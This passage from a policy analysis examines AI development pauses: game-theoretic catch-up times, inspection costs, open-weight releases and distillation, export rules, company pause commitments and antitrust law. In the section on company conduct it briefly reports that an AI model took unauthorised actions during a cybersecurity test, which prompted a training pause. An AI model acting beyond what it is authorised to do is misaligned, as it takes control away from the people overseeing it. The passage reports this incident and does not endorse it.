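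A leader can also slow down without stopping. At full speed it uses half its compute for capability research. Gan finds that it could cut this share to about 0.86 per cent and still never fall behind, because the follower's research is so slow. If the leader cuts it to 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But near the 0.86 per cent limit, the lead becomes so thin that the leader would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

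### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

When both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips continue to grow. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has more compute than one that cheats from the first day, so it takes less time to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan estimates that catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

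The next table varies one input, the strength of the follower's own research. The follower always starts six months behind. In every row but the last, it also starts at the same speed, so stronger research means it relies less on diffusion.

| Follower's research speed compared with the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if it cheats at once | If it cheats after 12 months | If it cheats after 24 months |
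|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 per cent | 81 per cent | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 27 per cent | 61 per cent | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 42 per cent | 41 per cent | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 71 per cent | None | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 100 per cent (same compute as the leader) | None | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Gan's main scenario assumes a weak follower. At the same level of capability, its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China is probably stronger than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, or roughly a seventh as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a seventh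 of the compute gives 37 per cent of the speed. At that speed, the table gives a catch-up time of about eight months instead of twelve. National totals are a crude guide to what the leading developers can use, but they suggest that Gan's main scenario overstates the leader's advantage.

A shorter catch-up time matters because it leaves less time to detect cheating. Gan models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a mutual race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to answer in time. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. A country that has a probability p of being caught therefore expects

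p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

from cheating. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying once p reaches 32 per cent. The less time there is before the cheat catches up, the more inspection it takes to reach 32 per cent, and inspection costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that. At the cost Gan assumes, the two limits meet at a catch-up time of 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspection good enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for it.

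Other assumptions move the date:

| Change to the main scenario | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
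| The follower's research is 27 per cent as fast as the leader's | 8.0 |
| The follower's research is 42 per cent as fast | 2.5 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so worth more to both sides. Unlike the other dates, 31.8 months marks when too little of Gan's 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

If the follower's research runs at 37 per cent of the leader's speed, as the chip totals suggest, the pause would last only a few months at Gan's cost of inspection. Gan says the payoffs and the cost of inspection are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction is more reliable, because in every version where the countries have any time to respond at the start, they have less later.

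Gan's standard for a sustainable pause is also low. A country that cheated would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat within 12 months would need about three and a half times as much inspection as the countries are willing to pay for even at the start. Governments that feared being overtaken might pay more, but their payoffs would also be different.

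Fear of catastrophe can weaken the agreement. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the chance is 80 per cent, as in the main scenario, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than start racing again, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after six months of safety research, and the pause is then sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

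The pace of compute growth is easier to check. OpenAI's 17-fold growth in two years closely matches Gan's doubling time of six months, but Bogaart and colleagues find that the new capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles only every nine months. Growth at that slower rate, or a fall in investment, would give a pause more time before a non-participant caught up. Investment could plausibly fall if companies can't use new chips to train better models. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed but acknowledges that a pause could change it.

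A follower that overtakes a paused leader also may not gain anything. In Gan's scenario, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader paused for all 36 months, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a military or cyber attack.

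Gan's main target is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 in its "AI 2040" scenario. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The five-year pause would last well beyond any of Gan's dates. Those dates don't apply directly to Plan A, since Gan's pause begins at a much lower level of capability, and by 2035 inspectors would have had six years to make their work cheaper and better. But Plan A would need those improvements, or some limit on the growth of compute, because the time available to respond would otherwise keep shrinking.

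### Six months alone, a couple of years together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI report, gives two shorter estimates without a formal model. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

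Six months is within the range of lags that others measured for 2025, so Scher and colleagues seem to treat the lag and the catch-up time as roughly the same. That would be right for a follower that gained nothing from diffusion. If half of China's progress came from diffusion, a six-month lag would give a catch-up time of about eight months, and Gan's assumptions give twelve. But the general lag at the end of 2026 was closer to three months than six. With a three-month lag, the simplified formula gives between three and eight months for any diffusion share up to 90 per cent, so six months is still a reasonable guess, though for different reasons than in 2025.

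The estimate for a joint pause is harder to assess because Scher and colleagues do not name the next closest developer. That developer would have much more catching up to do and would lose its two main sources of new knowledge, American and Chinese developers. It could still use whatever they had already published, including models with downloadable weights.

Either way, catching up with the paused leader would not immediately create the danger Scher and colleagues want to prevent. They add that nobody knows how long the step from the current frontier to superintelligence would take. If it took a year, a six-month head start would be a large part of the remaining time, and the follower would still have a year's work to do after reaching the old frontier. They use the figures to argue that a halt must eventually cover every country, with the United States and China leading a coalition strong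 enough to bring in or restrain the rest.

### One company or a whole country

When a single company slows down, the effect on the frontier can be tiny. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training a model. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

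A six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, mainly because its other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and preparing later stages of training, with help from its existing models. A delay that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this up for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

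Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland's results agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the same underlying forecasting model, so they do not confirm one another.

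If one American company stopped entirely, others would soon replace it at the frontier. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best scored 166. Open-weight models had been about eight points and four months behind on the same index, so a three-point gap is roughly six weeks. If any of the three companies had paused that month, the other two would have needed at most about six weeks to reach the level at which it stopped. Chinese developers could also have kept learning from the two that continued.

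A national pause removes those other sources too. Like the mtslive commentator, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, and it adds that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal. Gan's diffusion term describes this effect, which means that a country can pause for longer than its lag suggests before being caught, while a company mostly cannot. When a paused company restarted, though, its competitors' published work and people hired from them would help it catch up.

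The August post also describes how a country might slow down alone without giving up its lead. In one example, American regulators cap the risk each company may take, which lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones, or loosen them if China sped up. According to the post, it is better to slow down late, when AI is most dangerous and also most useful for safety research.

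Gan's results count against that timing when the follower is racing. A cap on monthly risk makes the leader's own programme safer, but it slows the leader most at high levels of capability, just as the follower is drawing level, so the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80 to 97 per cent. If the leader instead spreads the slowdown evenly, spending 5 per cent of its compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety throughout, the chance falls to 41 per cent. By December the AI Futures Project had also turned against basing limits on risk assessments for now, and favoured capping the compute that companies use for AI research.

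Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. Even so, the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before China agrees to anything, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious. American negotiators would then try to reach a deal such as Plan A. If they failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while also trying to slow China down.

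## Open-weight releases by developers outside a pause

The catch-up times in the previous section are for a single follower. If that follower publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters), everyone who downloads them catches up with the paused leader at the same time. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and other leading Chinese developers publish weights, and in late 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear such models will put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government.

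### What a download changes

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own or rented servers. It can turn customers away, watch for misuse and shut the model down, and its government can order it to do any of these. Once the developer publishes the weights, copies spread to computers in many countries, and deleting the original removes none of them. A state that joins a pause late can stop its companies from developing new models, but it can't recall weights they have already published.

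Safeguards on open-weight models are also much weaker. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, which takes far less compute than building it did. They can also leave out the filters that a company would run alongside its own model. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open-weight models or "monitor their usage", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

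Other developers can adapt a downloaded model or use it to produce training data, and no one can stop them by blocking an account. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have already built products on Chinese open models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

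Having a model's weights does not by itself enable a state to build the next model. Developers often keep their training data and many of their methods private, and a model with more than a trillion parameters needs a server full of advanced chips just to run. A small state could use such a model within days, but might need years to improve on it substantially.

### If the leaders stop and an outsider keeps releasing

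Suppose every American developer pauses, while one Chinese developer stays out and keeps publishing weights. At first, the best open-weight models move closer to the capabilities of the paused developers' best models. Those capabilities already existed, so the new danger comes from who can use them and with what safeguards. The paused companies also lose income, because customers can get a model that is almost as good for little more than the cost of running it.

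Once a developer outside the pause releases an open-weight model that matches the leaders' paused models, the leaders lose their advantage over everyone with enough chips to run it, including states with almost no AI industry. From then on, the best models are public, and the pause no longer limits how capable an AI anyone can use. Each participant still gives up just as much by holding back but gets less safety in return.

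An outsider's releases can break a pause even between states that trust each other. In the first example in the game theory section, a mutual pause is worth 4 to each state and racing alone is worth 3. If the releases lowered the value of the mutual pause by 2 and the value of racing alone by only 0.5, racing alone would be worth more (2.5 against 2), and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

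However, an open-weight holdout is less threatening than a closed one in one respect, because the paused developers can download its models too. If the leader pauses for a year, a closed rival keeps all the progress it makes in that time to itself, while an open rival's advantage is only what it has held back and what its staff have learned. The leader could restart from the public model, probably with more chips than the rival has. Open releases therefore damage the safety purpose of a pause more than the competitive position of the developers who keep it.

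The terms of a pause would have to specify whether participants may use an open-weight model released by a developer outside the pause if it is better than their own. Participants barred from using it would fall behind everyone else, but if they were allowed to use it, the models available to them would keep improving as fast as outside developers released better ones.

### The dispute over distillation

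How soon a developer outside a pause would overtake the paused developers depends partly on how much it has been copying their models. One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In one example from a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, making 10,750 training examples in two languages, and then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen further on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

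Distillation is legal in itself and common everywhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". According to the advisory, Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington in July.

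The agencies concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can copy a lot of data without owing most of its progress to it. Some details also look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek did its copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, among the models it copied.

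Reuters reported the same disagreement between the two governments. When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

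All three spoke anonymously, and each account suits the side it comes from. A better test may be under way. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new defences that Anthropic introduced in October, including a system for detecting bulk copying and limits on access to its models' reasoning. Anthropic said that these had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the reasoning text that copiers could extract. If Washington is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in the following months, unless the copiers move to other American companies, as Anthropic warned they might.

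### What a frozen frontier leaves to copy

When the frontier is paused, distillers have nothing new to copy. The Shanghai researchers themselves cautioned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Gan's simplified formula implies that a follower three months behind would reach the frozen frontier in three to eight months, for any diffusion share up to 90 per cent. The table shows how long the follower, working alone, would then take to move beyond that frontier by the distance the leader used to cover in six months. The table covers a range of shares because distillation is only one kind of diffusion and neither side has quantified its share.

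| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Time to go six months' worth beyond the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50 per cent | 12 months |
| 80 per cent | 30 months |
| 90 per cent | 60 months |

Depending on who is right about distillation, the date when the public level reaches the frozen frontier thus shifts by only a few months, but the time it takes to go well past the frontier could differ by years. The longest times are too optimistic, because they assume the follower's own research never speeds up. If its research speed doubled every year after it passed the frontier, as Gan expects from growing compute, the 60 months would fall to about 26 and the 12 months to about 9.

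A pause would keep distillers from getting better teacher models only if all the leading developers joined it, since distillers could otherwise switch to whichever one was still advancing. The paused companies would also have to withhold any stronger models they had already trained but not released. A pause on training alone would let them release those models, giving distillers better teachers.

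### Rules proposed in Beijing and Washington

China already has the beginnings of a system for controlling releases. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters. *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry wanted to prevent loss of control over technologies and their "improper proliferation". According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the criteria for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten (summarised in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what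 China classes as "core data".

In 凤凰网's Chinese-language interview *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, in most cases as soon as the exporter filed. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. So would access through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

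The proposal has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing. According to the same account, cited by Stan, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing within a week. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the draft appeared. But companies must now register before they export a listed technology, so the ministry gets advance notice. If Beijing joined a pause, it could replace automatic licences with case-by-case decisions without building a new system.

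The debate in Washington has been about keeping Chinese models out. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, unnamed sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately urging American regulators to tighten restrictions on open models, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI、Anthropic被曝游说封堵开源模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI joined a public letter against curbs. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but this did not rule out support for other restrictions. He wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed, and an open-weight model could fail such a test simply because users can remove its safeguards.

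By mid-October, Zhou reports, the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Two proposals in Congress were narrower:

- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese companies. It also covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model, for example by further training or distillation.

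Both rules cover only what the government uses. They might protect it from hidden flaws in foreign software, but they would not stop an outsider's release from spreading elsewhere.

### The case for open release, and against a ban

Supporters of open release argue that it gives poorer countries and small companies advanced AI that they could not otherwise afford. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned in a July letter that "premature restrictions" would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). An association of nearly 200 American startups said that banning Chinese models would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Many of these companies have money at stake,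 but they could still be right about whom a ban would harm.

These are mainly arguments for wide access to the capabilities that exist now. A pause could accommodate them by forbidding open releases only above an agreed level, set below the frozen frontier. Open developers would then give up less than if they had to stop publishing altogether.

An American ban on using open-weight models from a developer outside the pause would work poorly. Law-abiding American companies would comply, but criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies, and regulators would struggle to recognise a model that someone had retrained and renamed. A ban could reduce the commercial reward for publishing weights, but only the developer's own government can reliably prevent a release. Any agreement with the Chinese government would therefore have to include limits on open releases by Chinese developers.

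### Would open developers keep publishing once they led?

A developer that is behind loses little by publishing its weights, because customers willing to pay for the best model already go elsewhere, and a free model attracts users. If it took the lead, publishing would give its rivals the best model on the market. Even now, Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights.

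The Chinese government might also object. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A Trivium China podcast about those talks described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against security risks. The lenient treatment of open source in the October draft suggests that Beijing still gave more weight to competitiveness, but Chinese models were behind at the time.

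Some companies would have a reason to support open releases even by leading developers. Zhou points out that Nvidia benefits when more people run open models, because running them requires chips. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October. An American pause would bind both companies, but a chipmaker in a country outside the pause could have the same motive.

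Most developers have more incentive to release model weights while they are behind the paused developers than once they are ahead. An outsider would therefore most likely continue releasing weights until it had roughly caught up, then withhold those of its best models. Existing frontier capabilities would first spread around the world, and the paused developers would then face a rival whose new models they could not download.

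## The record of AI companies' commitments

Developers' incentives suggest that few would pause alone, but their conduct is more direct evidence. Since 2023, several leading companies have promised to stop or slow down under certain conditions, and two of them have halted some of their training for a few weeks.

### An appeal in 2023 and a promise withdrawn in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

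Some of the companies may not have wanted to stop. Amodei saw little use in a pause at that time, and a company that sees no use in pausing will carry on even if it is certain its rivals will stop. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in the same year. The episode is therefore weak evidence about conditional cooperation, particularly because the letter gave companies no way to commit to stopping if the others did.

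Later in 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety measures. This condition depended on the capability of Anthropic's own models, so the commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Atlas Daily headline, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, describes the change as a choice to race rather than delay risky AI. The new policy kept a narrower duty. If Anthropic is in the lead and the danger is serious, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead.

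This amounts to a rule of never pausing alone for long. A company two months ahead of its rivals could have to delay for up to two months, and a company level with them would not have to delay. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, so the rule might have required no delay that month. Outsiders would struggle to check a company's lead, because it depends partly on unreleased models.

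### What the companies said and did between June and September

In June, Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic set a new condition for pausing. "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", they wrote, provided that other frontier developers verifiably did the same. They meant that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The countries that mattered most were the United States and China, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Favaro and Clark thought that a company pausing alone would change which company led without giving the world a chance to deliberate.

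Nobody could hold Anthropic to this forecast, because it does not specify which other developers would have to pause, how many would be enough, or how long the pause would last. Anthropic did signal to rivals that a leading company might see the race as an assurance game, which is useful if they believe it.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July came from employees, so it committed no company. It starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

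That summer both companies also paused some training, although no rival had agreed to stop with them. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI.

These pauses are the best examples so far of frontier developers pausing alone, and they happened while both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares. They were also short and partial, and both followed accidents. They show that a company will stop briefly when it is alarmed by its own models, which is different from stopping because the next generation might be dangerous. Rivals had little chance to reciprocate, since Anthropic disclosed its halt only around the beginning of September. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the frontier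 needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei's essay of 12 September was a change of position. In January he had still considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei now proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

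1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outsiders, who check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", he wrote.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards "as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support to be legal.
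3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible".

Puel writes that no laboratory had committed itself to unilateral measures before the first step, which overlooks Anthropic's 2023 policy. Puel also calls the step modest, which seems fair, since it didn't slow anyone down.

Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he told employees the company was considering slowing development. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, but a company can hold back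 a finished model while it continues work on the next one.

Musk and Hassabis both replied with broad agreement, but neither reply committed a company to slowing down. Musk wrote "Dario is right". In an interview that summer, he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, since they have the expertise to find problems and an incentive to report them. Hassabis thought "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. He had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

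Two other chief executives refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said every laboratory already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and could set its own pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

The effect of Zuckerberg's refusal would depend on the pledge's participation threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the other four large American developers had about 84 per cent of the five companies' combined compute. A pledge among the five could take effect without Meta if the threshold were 75 per cent of that compute, but not if it were 90 per cent.

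### Anthropic's voluntary steps in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work had not advanced far enough by January (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026). More than 100 technical employees were moving from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

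The essay also described two delays to finished models. Anthropic had put off the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic also announced its experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research.

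Lotz reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only days. Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, and a company can give up a good deal of its lead without slowing frontier AI much.

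Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of the essay, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. The company had listed its shares on 19 November after raising 81 billion dollars in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The rise is slight evidence against the fear that signing a conditional pledge would lower a company's share price. But share prices move for many reasons, and the delay did not affect the products that Anthropic was already selling. Shareholders might react differently to a pause of a year.

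Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the nearest thing to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February. Amodei's statement does not depend on what rivals do, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and he gave no test by which an outsider could tell when the company should stop.

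Reports in early December differed on Amodei's position on a wider halt. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he supported a pause only if it was verifiable and included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred national regulation, export controls on chips and limits on distillation. The second version fits better with what he had written a week earlier.

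### Which promises anyone has acted on

| Depends on | Promise or statement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | Anthropic, 2023: stop training if safety measures fall behind | Withdrawn in February |
| Nobody else | Anthropic, September: admit embedded evaluators | Begun, with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Nobody else | OpenAI, September: admit embedded evaluators | Promised |
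| Nobody else | Anthropic, November: delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Under way |
| Nobody else | Anthropic, November: wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Adopted as an experiment |
| Nobody else | Anthropic, November: stop if it no longer believes AI can be built safely | Not triggered |
| Other companies | Anthropic, February: delay if ahead, until the lead is gone | No known use |
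| Other companies | Anthropic, June: slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do | Condition not met |
| Other companies | Amodei, September: common standards and limits on the rate of progress | No agreement |
| States | Amodei, September: coordination with authoritarian governments | Left to governments |
| States | Amodei, November: a wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | No law |
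| States | Amodei, December: consider a halt if other major countries join | Condition not met |

The only commitments companies have acted on are unilateral, and all of these have been small or short. No company has kept or broken a conditional promise, because none of the conditions has been met.

Anthropic withdrew the unilateral promise that could have cost a company the most. It needed no one's consent to do so and faced no penalty apart from criticism. Rivals deciding whether to rely on a conditional pledge would have to consider that the company that made it might rewrite it in the same way just as the condition was about to be met. A contract could prevent this by requiring the other signatories' consent to any change, but a contract between competitors is also the kind of commitment the law is most likely to forbid.

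### Why companies may stop alone but perhaps not together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company that pauses by itself. If several competitors agree to pause together, each limits its output in return for the others doing the same. Courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

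Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Judges might be more lenient toward agreements to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, because those risks would fall mostly on people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow a lenient federal policy.

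The features that make a pledge to pause more trustworthy also increase its antitrust risk. Of Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a coordinated pause, the purely voluntary one raises little concern and a contract between developers raises the most. A shared auditor is easier to defend than a contract, but one company's failed test would still restrict what another could sell. A legal requirement to pause would largely remove the risk, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement among themselves.

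On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders had welcomed it. The suit alleges that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs face a difficulty, because praising a competitor's proposal is very different from agreeing to restrict output. Still, the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage conditional pledges, which take the form "we will if you will".

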